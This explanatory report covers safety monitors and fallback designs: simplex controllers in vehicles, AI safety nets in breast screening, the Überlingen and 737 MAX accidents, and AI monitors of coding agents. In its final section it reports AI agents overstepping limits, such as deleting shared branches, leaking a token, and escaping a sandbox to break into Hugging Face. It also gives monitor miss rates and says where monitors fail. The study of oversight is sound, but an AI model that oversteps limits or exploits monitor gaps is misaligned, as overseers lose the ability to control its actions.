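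The results show that much of the downside of caution is avoidable, but the safety guarantee covers only faults in obstacle detection, and it assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors. If lane detection fails at the same time, the monitor can ignore an obstacle that the AI has missed. Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal, but their formulas show that it can be large when both functions fail. Suppose a lane fault alone causes a crash 10% of the time, a missed obstacle alone causes one 90% of the time, and a lane fault misleads the monitor half the time. With both faults present, the crash risk is 91% for the AI alone, 10% with Perception Simplex and about 50% with Synergistic Simplex. The extra risk is marginal only if the two faults rarely coincide, and they may coincide more often because both functions use the same sensor data.

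The guarantee would not have covered the Tempe crash, because the pedestrian was moving. For most of the approach she was in a neighbouring lane, where the lane-aware monitor would only have released the accelerator. She was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, but by then the car could no longer stop. The cruder monitor, which brakes for anything close enough ahead, might have done better. Some stops that look unnecessary for parked obstacles are useful when the obstacle is a person who may step into the car's lane.

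### Diverse sensors and narrower conditions

Engineers can also build the monitor's perception from several different parts. For instance, glare that blinds a camera need not affect radar, which measures distance differently. Bloomfield and Rushby propose layers in which any guard that uses machine learning for perception has a simpler or different guard of its own, and the last layer is conventional engineering that people can fully verify. How much each layer adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others.

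Their other main suggestion is to narrow the operating conditions to what they call a micro-ODD, from "operational design domain", the set of conditions a system is designed for. For example, a shuttle might run at no more than 30 km/h on a fixed route. Even with the pessimistic braking of 3 m/s², it can stop in 15 m, so its monitor only has to detect obstacles reliably at that distance. With the lidar values used above, the monitor would be certain to detect anything taller than 25 cm. The engineers can also map the route in advance, which makes the problem a little more like the F-16's.

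This reply works, but only by giving up part of what the AI was for. Something also has to check that the shuttle is still within its conditions. Checking a speed limit is easy, but judging whether fog has become too thick for the sensors is another perception problem, though usually an easier one than finding a pedestrian.

### No safe state

Fixed-wing aircraft in flight have no safe state, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of them fly in circles that don't cross, which gives people time to intervene. Their proof treats a plan as permanently safe if the machine can repeat the plan's last command forever. A real aircraft runs out of fuel, so circling is safe only for a while, and a person or a machine still has to land it.

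Auto GCAS has the same limit. It prevents only ground collisions, then returns control to a pilot who may still be unconscious. In the 2016 rescue, the student regained consciousness during the automatic pull-up and helped pull the aircraft up. If he had stayed unconscious, the system could have prevented the next ground collision too, but it could not have landed the aircraft.

Some machines have no neutral setting. One of Phan and colleagues' test systems is an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. A backup that stops the insulin protects the patient from dangerously low blood sugar, but blood sugar then rises and eventually becomes dangerously high.

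In such cases, engineers can define safety over a limited period and arrange for help to arrive before that period ends. The monitor must include the remaining fuel or time in the machine's state. An AI-flown aircraft, for example, would have to turn back while the backup could still reach a runway. This applies the braking rule with a much longer stopping distance.

### Harms without a boundary

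All these designs require someone to write down which states are unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that fault tolerance in general depends on well-defined safety requirements, because without them nothing can detect that the system has entered an error state.

Engineers don't always need a full set of equations. For their rover, Nesti and colleagues used a safety envelope, a set of simple limits such as those on speed and distance to obstacles. Such an envelope can miss unusual dangers and stop harmless actions, but a simple program can enforce it.

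No such limit exists for the brain-scan software. The harm is a wrong verdict, and a monitor could recognise every wrong verdict only if it could read the scans better than the software, in which case the hospital would use the monitor to read them instead.

A simple monitor and a backup controller can keep a coding agent only partly safe. The monitor can block the agent from deleting files outside its project or contacting any address that is not on a list, and the backup controller can restore files from an earlier copy. Those limits would prevent serious damage, but they would not have stopped the agent that sent a file of raw invoice rows to an approved auditor. To catch that, a person or another AI has to compare the file's contents with what the user asked for.

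## What happens when the AI is the safety net behind a human?

An AI safety net can catch dangers that a person has missed, and it doesn't influence the person's first judgement because it gives its warning only afterward. In German breast screening, one such system alerted radiologists to 204 cancers on scans they had just passed as healthy. But a safety net can also cause an accident if it contradicts another safeguard, or if it acts on bad data with too much power. The first happened in a mid-air collision in 2002, and the second in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

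### The person judges first

No simple monitor can recognise a missed tumour, but a hospital can have an AI recheck scans that a radiologist has cleared. The order matters because radiologists who see an AI's marks while reading can overlook tumours that the AI missed, as happened in the Nottingham experiment. With a safety net, the radiologist reaches a verdict before seeing any marks, so if the AI misses a tumour that the radiologist found, the radiologist's finding stands.

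A safety net of this kind can change a verdict from "healthy" to "suspicious" but never the reverse, so it can lower the miss rate but can't prevent unnecessary recalls of healthy women.

Even with this order, a radiologist who knows the AI is there as a backup may read less carefully, and automation bias can still affect the second look. Another arrangement hides the AI's result from the radiologists altogether. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which scans above a set risk score went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them.

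### The German PRAIM study

Screening misses many cancers that a safety net could catch. According to the same paper, the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, although two radiologists read each scan.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, which followed 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In all, 119 radiologists read the women's scans. In the German programme, two radiologists read each scan, and if either finds it suspicious, a conference of at least three doctors decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

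The radiologists could use ordinary viewing software or a viewer with AI from the company Vara. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer. The AI scored every scan for suspiciousness, and Vara set the safety net's threshold so that about 1.5% of scans would exceed it. If a radiologist judged one of those scans unsuspicious, the viewer showed an alert and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist then changed or kept the verdict.

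In the AI group, 3,959 scans exceeded the threshold. Radiologists had already found 1,726 of them suspicious, so the alert appeared for the other 2,233. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts, or 48%. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of the cancers found in the AI group.

These alerts were rare enough for people to take seriously. There was about one for every 117 women, and one in 11 alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. Among the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group.

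Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be slightly too strong, since the other radiologist could have sent some of those scans to the conference anyway. Of the 204, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts. Some DCIS never becomes dangerous, and women with that kind gain nothing from treatment.

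Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues left that to a follow-up after two to three years. Until then, the combined miss rate of radiologists and the safety net can't be calculated from the study.

After statistical adjustment, the AI group had 6.7 cancers detected per 1,000 women and the control group 5.7, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

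### Why the radiologists' choice matters

The adjustment was necessary because the radiologists chose when to use the AI, and some chose scan by scan. The viewer's second function tagged scans as "normal", and radiologists could see these tags in their work list before opening the scans. Some read the tagged scans in the AI viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest. They had practical reasons, such as a zoom function that the AI viewer initially lacked.

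The AI group therefore received too many easy scans. By the study's counts, radiologists found 14.2 cancers per 1,000 untagged scans but only 0.17 per 1,000 tagged ones. If the AI viewer had made no difference, they would have found about 5.9 cancers per 1,000 scans in the AI group and 6.7 in the control group, because of the mix of scans alone. The actual unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so the raw comparison probably understates the benefit.

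The recall figures depend even more on the adjustment. Before adjustment, the AI group had 44.5 recalls per 1,000 and the control group had 38.4, so recalls were 16% higher with AI. After adjustment, they were slightly lower. The tags can't explain this change, because the AI group had more recalls among both tagged and untagged scans. It is probably because radiologists who recall more women also used the AI viewer more often. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for which radiologists read each scan as well as for its tag.

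The researchers changed their analysis plan when they learned of the switching, used simulations to choose a new method, and checked it in several ways. In one check, they applied the method to a made-up intervention that should have had no effect, and they found almost none. The work is careful, although their affiliations include Vara.

Still, researchers can adjust only for what they recorded. A radiologist might have switched viewers because a scan looked difficult at first glance, regardless of its tag. A randomised trial spreads difficult scans evenly between the groups, even if nobody can measure difficulty, because scans are assigned to the AI at random.

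### The "normal" tag is a different design

The software shows the "normal" tag before the radiologist reads the scan, so the tag is not a safety net. In the AI group, the software tagged 59.4% of scans as normal. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged scan, 30 seconds on one with no tag or alert, and 99 seconds on one that triggered the safety net.

Eisemann and colleagues suggest that automation bias from the tag may even help, by making radiologists less likely to recall healthy women. The same bias could make them overlook a tumour in a tagged scan. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in tagged scans, but the study doesn't yet show how many they missed.

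PRAIM tested the tag and the safety net together, so the 17.6% increase in cancer detection reflects their combined use. The 204 cancers found through the safety net amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, which suggests that it accounts for most of the increase. It can't account for any fall in recalls, because it can only add to them.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged scans. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer scans to read. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15.0% lower.

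### Trials that give the AI a larger role

In Sweden's MASAI trial, described in ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readings. In the AI group, one radiologist read each scan the AI rated low-risk, and two read each scan it rated high-risk. The AI also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas, so MASAI doesn't test a safety net, in which the AI checks a scan after a human has read it.

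A Spanish trial published in 2026 went further and tested a strategy in which no human read low-risk scans. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes how the AI scored 31,301 women's scans from 1 to 10. It classified scans scoring 1 to 7 as normal on its own, and two radiologists read the others with its help. Every scan also went through the usual double reading without AI, so the researchers could compare both strategies on the same women.

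| | PRAIM (Germany) | MASAI (Sweden) | Spanish trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the comparison was made | Radiologists chose when to use AI | Random assignment | Both strategies on every scan |
| Role of the AI | Tags scans as normal; alerts radiologists to possible misses | Decides whether one or two radiologists read a scan | Decides whether anyone reads a scan |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI and without | 6.7 and 5.7 (adjusted) | 6.4 and 5.0 | 7.3 and 6.3 |
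| Recalls with AI | 2.5% lower (adjusted; could be chance) | 2.2% of women, against 2.0% (interim result) | 14.8% higher |
| Cancers appearing between screenings | Left to follow-up | 12% fewer (could be chance) | Not a primary outcome |
| Radiologists' workload with AI | Not directly compared | 44% lower | 63.6% lower |

The final MASAI figures come from a position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The recall rates come from an interim analysis of 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. In that analysis, the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. The Spanish results come from the trial's abstract, which France's Institut National du Cancer reproduces.

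Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, help show whether screening is finding more dangerous cancers or just more harmless ones. If the extra cancers are dangerous, finding them early should leave fewer to appear later. MASAI's 12% reduction in interval cancers suggests this, but the researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, and it did not establish that interval cancers fell. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that the lead researcher, Kristina Lång, takes the results to mean that radiologists can use AI to find more cancers safely.

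The kinds of cancer found also differ. The position paper reports that most of MASAI's extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. PRAIM found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, but DCIS made up about 60% of that increase, and the rise in invasive cancers could have been due to chance.

In Spain, the AI strategy failed the trial's test for recalls, which rose by 14.8% (95% interval 9.0% to 20.6%). The extra cancers and recalls both came from standard digital mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, both rates stayed stable and workload still fell by 65.5%. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the researchers, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot of the Reina Sofía University Hospital, conclude that partly automated screening is feasible.

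During the trial, the usual double reading could still pick up a cancer that the AI had scored as low-risk. A clinic that adopted the Spanish method would lose that protection. For example, if the AI began to misjudge scans from a new machine, nobody would read the ones it scored as low-risk. Spot checks would be of limited help. In PRAIM, radiologists found one cancer in about 5,800 tagged scans, and at that rate a check of 1,000 scans would most likely find none. MASAI keeps at least one radiologist on every scan and has better evidence on interval cancers, so for now it is the safer model for a clinic that needs to reduce its workload.

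### Two safeguards, opposite orders

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at right angles at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. The two crews had about half a minute to think about an alert, whereas a radiologist can take a minute and a half.

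Both aircraft also carried TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which uses fixed rules and contains no learned AI. When it calculates that two aircraft may collide, it first warns both crews. If the danger persists, it instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend, and the pilots fly the manoeuvre by hand. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigators, gives the sequence.

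| Seconds before collision | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Unaware of the conflict or just noticing it | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly | Pilot in command asks for a descent during the message | |
| 36 | | Crew starts to descend; TCAS says to climb | TCAS says to descend; the crew obeys |
| 33 | | Copilot points out the instruction to climb; the pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down | Descending |
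| 29 | Repeats the order | Confirms it | Descending |
| 22 | | Descending | TCAS says to descend faster |
| 13 | Doesn't hear the Boeing's report | Descending | Reports that it is descending on TCAS instructions |
| 8 | Attending to another aircraft | TCAS says to climb faster; the crew keeps descending | Descending |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

The controller or TCAS alone would probably have prevented the collision. The controller acted too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft, but BFU found that his order would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. BFU also assumes that the Tupolev crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend.

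TCAS could reverse its instructions during an encounter, but only under strict conditions. One was that the aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The designers set these conditions to avoid frequent reversals, which would have undermined pilots' trust. The two aircraft never met these conditions as they descended together, and the instruction to descend faster brought the Boeing closer to the Tupolev's height.

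The rules did not make clear whom the crew should obey. The Tupolev operator's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but it also named the controller's instructions and the crew's own lookout as the most important protection against collisions. International rules left pilots free to use their best judgement. The TCAS manufacturer called its system a "backup" to air traffic control, which the BFU thought could suggest that the controller had priority. The word is ambiguous because a backup can be an extra source of advice or the final authority.

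In October 2002, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's order, unless doing so would be too dangerous. TCAS is the better choice in such a conflict because it coordinates its instructions to the two crews, which works only if both obey. The controller doesn't automatically see those instructions and has to hear about them by radio. In this case, the Boeing's crew reported their instruction 23 seconds after receiving it.

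In screening, by contrast, it makes sense to let the radiologist overrule the safety net, because the radiologist has time to look again and nobody else's safety depends on an immediate, matching response. In both settings, everyone involved needs to know the order of priority before an alert appears.

Überlingen also shows how a safety net that is normally silent can fail unnoticed. The controller's radar normally displayed its own collision warning, which would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. Technicians had switched the radar to a reduced mode for maintenance, which made the warning unavailable. Nothing on the screen showed this, and the controller didn't know. He was also working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested. A controller in Karlsruhe did get a warning and tried to call Zurich, but the direct phone lines were also out of service.

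When a safety net is normally silent, users can't tell from its silence whether it has been switched off. BFU therefore recommended that controllers' workstations show when the warning is unavailable. It also wanted the audible alarm to continue until someone acknowledges it. On the night of the collision, that alarm sounded once, 32 seconds before impact, and nobody in the control room noticed it.

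### One faulty sensor

Unlike TCAS, which only gives pilots instructions, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX moved the controls itself. Boeing added it to improve how the aircraft handled when a pilot was flying by hand with the nose high. Working in the background, it adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS was conventional software with no learned AI.

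On 28 October 2018, mechanics replaced that sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia. The NTSC, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found in its final report that the replacement read 21 degrees off and that the installation test did not reveal the error. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew cut power to the system that adjusts the tail. They landed safely, but their fault report didn't mention that they had cut the power.

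The following morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. They began a checklist for conflicting speed readings and did not recognise that the tail adjustment was the problem. The NTSC says multiple alerts, repeated MCAS activations and radio calls contributed to their difficulty controlling the aircraft. It crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing everyone on board. Five months later, a similar malfunction brought down a 737 MAX in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. The two crashes killed 346 people.

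The two Lion Air flights show why being able to override a safety net may not be enough. Both crews could cut the power, but only one realized in time that it needed to. The NTSC considered the design and certification of MCAS inadequate. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that the NTSC's report lists nine contributing factors, including the reliance on a single sensor.

The American aviation regulator's review of the aircraft (FAA, 2022) treats MCAS's use of one sensor, its repeated commands, and how far it could move the tail as separate safety issues. A panel of international regulators found that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development while reducing its trigger to a single sensor, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*. A more powerful system needs better evidence before it acts,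 but relying on a single sensor gave MCAS less evidence.

The redesigned software compares two sensors, according to FAA text quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee. Two sensors can't show which of them is wrong, but a disagreement is reason enough for a safety net not to activate and to leave the flying to the pilot, who then has to know that something is wrong. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists a cockpit alert for disagreeing sensors among the required changes; the Lion Air aircraft had no such alert. AVweb's *737 MAX* reports that the changes also limit the nose-down commands and the system's authority over the tail.

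### How much power the net should have

A safety net with too little authority can't help a person who is unable to respond. Auto GCAS has to take control of the F-16 to save an unconscious pilot, and it does so only when doing nothing would almost certainly be worse. MCAS, by contrast, could act on one faulty reading during an otherwise normal climb.

An AI safety net also needs tighter limits because engineers can't work out in advance when an opaque AI will act. They could do this for TCAS and MCAS by reading the rules, although they failed to foresee some of the consequences. They therefore have to measure the AI's false alarms and make sure people can tolerate the effect of each one.

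If the AI in PRAIM had had the authority to recall a woman whenever it raised an alert, with no radiologist able to reject it, the AI group would have had up to 1,692 more recalls, an increase of about 15%. Some of those women may have had cancer. Follow-up of the rejected alerts should show how many, and a screening programme needs that number to judge whether radiologists should keep the power to dismiss alerts.

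## How does one AI monitor another, and how well does it work?

An AI monitor judges another AI by its actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, before or after the actions run. In published tests, monitors catch most plainly dangerous actions but miss many whose danger depends on what the user meant. In Anthropic's own test, the monitor in Claude Code let through 17% of real actions that went beyond the user's request. In an independent test built on ambiguous requests, it let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the request.

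### Four choices in the design

No simple rule could have stopped the agent that sent raw invoice rows to an approved auditor, but a language model might have, because it can compare the action with the user's instructions. How likely it is to catch such an action depends on four design choices.

The first design choice is whether to check actions before or after the agent takes them. Checking beforehand can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait, so each check must be quick and use little compute. A monitor that reads the record afterwards can take longer and consider the whole session. That is soon enough to stop an intrusion that develops over days, but too late if the agent has already deleted a database that has no backup.

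Designers also decide what the monitor receives. It can get the agent's actions, their results, the agent's messages, or its chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many language models write out before they act. More material gives the monitor more evidence, but the agent wrote some of it, and an attacker may have written other parts, such as a web page with planted instructions.

Monitors also differ in their power to stop an action. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes advisory reviews, which can record a rejection while leaving the action free to run, from effective gates, in which the rejection itself stops the action.

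The last choice is when to call a person. Sending every alarm to a person brings back the interruptions the monitor was meant to remove, but if no alarms reach a person, nobody notices an agent that keeps trying dangerous actions.

Two systems in use show how differently companies make these choices.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | OpenAI's internal monitor |
|---|---|---|
| When it checks | Before an action runs | After the agent has acted |
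| What it receives | The user's messages and the agent's commands | Conversations, tool use and written reasoning |
| What it can do | Block the action | Alert people and, in some critical cases, pause the work |
| When a person steps in | After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After a high-priority alert, typically within 15 minutes |

### How auto mode checks an action

Anthropic introduced the feature as a research preview in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). The company already kept a log of harm done by its own coding agents. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes these incidents to agents that were trying to help but took more initiative than the user intended.

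An action goes through the following steps:

1. Fixed rules let harmless actions through, such as reading or searching files. They also allow edits inside the project folder, because programmers can review those later in the version history.
2. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, which is itself a language model. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt.
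3. If the first answer is to block, the classifier considers the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over the approvals. If the agent is running with no user present, the program ends.

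The classifier applies more than 20 rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review. It must also judge whether the user authorised the action. In one case from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. Auto mode is designed to block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

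Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the record before the classifier reads it, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier actions, which are the usual source of planted instructions. A separate scanner checks those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

The company compared this arrangement with two others. When the classifier also received the agent's messages and the results, it did worse on overeager actions. When it received only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. Under the chosen arrangement, if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that job in a search or made up its name.

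### The error rates of March 2026

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms on real actions | Misses on real overeager actions | Misses on artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

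The 17% is the most informative of these figures because it comes from actions that agents tried to take, but it is also the least precise. About nine misses in 52 cases is consistent with a true miss rate of roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes actions that nobody noticed, which a classifier may also be more likely to miss.

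In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

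Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for users who had switched off permission prompts altogether, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. Such careful users may be rare, since testers in Anthropic's later study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

### What the rates mean when danger is rare

Suppose 10 of an agent's next 10,000 actions are dangerous. With a miss rate of 17%, the monitor catches about 8 of them and lets about 2 through. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it also blocks about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions. Only about one in six blocked actions is dangerous, even though the monitor classifies more than 99% of all actions correctly.

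In general, if a share p of actions is dangerous, the miss rate is m and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of alarms that are real is

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

The share of alarms that are real falls as the agent improves. If only one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the monitor still blocks about 40 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are real. Anyone reading the alarms would find nearly all of them false, even though the monitor's error rates haven't changed.

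With the quick answer alone, the monitor would catch about 9 of the 10 dangerous actions and block about 850 harmless ones. With the second stage added, it catches about one fewer dangerous action but blocks about 810 fewer harmless ones.

Whether 40 false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after each one. In auto mode, the agent usually tries another approach. If a person had to review all 48 alarms at five minutes each, finding the eight dangerous actions would take four hours.

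The miss rate is also hard to measure because dangerous cases are rare. In Jarmak's example, 20 of 1,000 items are defective. A representative sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A company therefore needs to collect or plant extra dangerous cases, as Anthropic did, and then correct for their true frequency.

### An independent test with ambiguous requests

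Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as deleting old files or restarting faulty services. The requests made the user's aim clear, but many did not specify the exact targets or the scope of the action. One asked the agent to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also held similarly named jobs the user had not asked it to cancel. For each request, the researchers decided in advance which items the agent was allowed to change.

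The agents made or attempted 253 changes in isolated test environments. Another AI model labeled each change by comparing it with the list of permitted targets, and a human reviewer agreed with the labels on 44 of 50 sampled changes.

| | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 changes | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 sent to the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
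| The 93 never sent to it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

The last row consists of edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without a check. Anthropic allowed them because programmers can review them later. Ji and colleagues point out that this reason is weaker when the folder contains files that record the state of a working system, as it did in their test. An edit can then have the same effect as a command that the classifier would have checked. The agents used whatever tool was available and weren't trying to avoid the monitor.

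This gap in coverage explains only part of the difference between 17% and 81%. If the classifier had caught every dangerous action it received, the 51 unchecked edits would still have produced a miss rate of 36%. But it missed 70% of those it did receive, which has more to do with the difficulty of the test. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic used cases in which agents had overreached during ordinary work. Ji and colleagues say that their figure comes from a stress test and doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

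Limiting what the classifier sees protects it from manipulation but probably hurt its performance here. The agent often learns from a search result whether a job belongs to the user, and the classifier never receives those results. Anthropic had warned at launch that auto mode could let risky actions through when the user's intent was ambiguous or the agent had too little information about its surroundings.

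The classifier also missed more dangerous actions when the request named a single target (94.4%) than when it covered a wide range (77.6%), although the mix of tasks accounts for part of that difference. On high-impact systems, such as those serving real users, it missed fewer dangerous actions than on low-impact ones (74.7% against 88.1%), but its false alarm rate was higher (34.8% against 9.2%).

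Overall, auto mode made little difference to how these tasks ended. The same agent completed 29.7% of them safely without it and 32.8% with it, a gain of four tasks out of 128. Results were noticeably better for restarting services and slightly worse for deleting old files.

A company can use these miss rates only as starting points for estimating how often a monitor would miss problems with its own agents. The 17% is the better starting point if its programmers give precise instructions in projects with good version history. If they ask agents to tidy up shared systems where many people's jobs and files have similar names, the company should expect a rate closer to the figures of Ji and colleagues.

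### The retests of August 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic reported on two weeks of tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public or private. The classifier's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

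The better evidence comes from attacks that Apollo didn't share with Anthropic. The improved classifier caught about half of the ones the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of the ones the earlier version had caught. Anthropic couldn't have tuned the classifier to these attacks, so the improvement probably extends beyond the examples Apollo shared. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate for ordinary work, since these attacks were more malicious than anything its agents do unprompted.

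Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested planted instructions against Anthropic's newest models, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded with auto mode on. But such attempts succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against the same models without auto mode, so the result is little evidence of how well the monitor works.

Neither test repeated the ambiguous requests, so they don't show whether the 81% has fallen. Anthropic's August account also doesn't mention sending edits inside the project folder to the classifier. It does describe one change that addresses misread consent. In auto mode, the classifier should now never approve leaks of code or secrets, even if the user seems to have asked for them. A user who really wants to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This works for actions that are rarely legitimate, but not for deleting old files, which users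 often request.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Its August test results cover only Claude Code.

### OpenAI's internal monitor

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use because the agents can access some company systems and read the code of their own safeguards. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the earlier version of the monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking to review each session within 30 minutes of its end, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, and sent suspicious cases to people. It covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic.

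OpenAI described a larger version on 29 October 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, it has four layers, and each examines fewer cases in more depth:

- Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. They are set to catch as much as possible, so they raise many false alarms.
- An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
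- An investigating agent reconstructs what happened, and can write and run code to examine the evidence.
- For sensitive work, a further check compares the agent's record with outside evidence such as network logs, and decides whether to alert a person.

Internal coding sessions skip the first layer and go straight to the AI reviewer, which checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is also moving toward checks at least every 30 minutes. Some critical alerts pause the work automatically, so this version is no longer purely advisory.

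To look for problems the first layer missed, OpenAI sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the first layer cleared. If the reviewer finds three real problems in that sample, the first layer probably missed about 60 in total. The estimate omits any problem that the reviewer also fails to recognise.

The network logs in the last layer add evidence that the agent does not write itself, unlike its reasoning and its account of the work. They record a connection whatever the agent says about it.

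In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It has since replayed the agents' recorded behaviour through the new monitor, which raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in.

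That would have left plenty of time to stop the agents. However, OpenAI strengthened the monitor after the incident, knowing what had happened, so the replay can't show how the system would handle a new kind of failure. A live case in September is better evidence. A model in training found a way onto the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

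One live success isn't enough to calculate a miss rate, and NDTV Profit doesn't report one. The times are short enough for slow dangers like the Hugging Face intrusion, but an agent can delete a production database in seconds, so a check like auto mode's has to happen before that kind of action.

### How far to trust written reasoning

OpenAI's monitor reads the agent's reasoning, while Anthropic keeps the agent's own text away from its classifier. Both companies have evidence for their choice. OpenAI's study *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the reasoning did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only the actions. The companies are also partly looking for different things. An overeager agent believes its action is justified, and its text may persuade the monitor too. An agent that is cheating on a test or deceiving its user may reveal this only in its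 reasoning, because its actions look normal. Anthropic regards the two methods as complementary.

Researchers call reasoning monitorable if a monitor can use it to predict some property of the agent's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, explain that reasoning can fail to be monitorable because the relevant information is missing or because it is in a form the monitor can't understand. The reasoning doesn't have to be complete to be monitorable. If a model skips writing down that 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication, a monitor that knows this can still follow the calculation.

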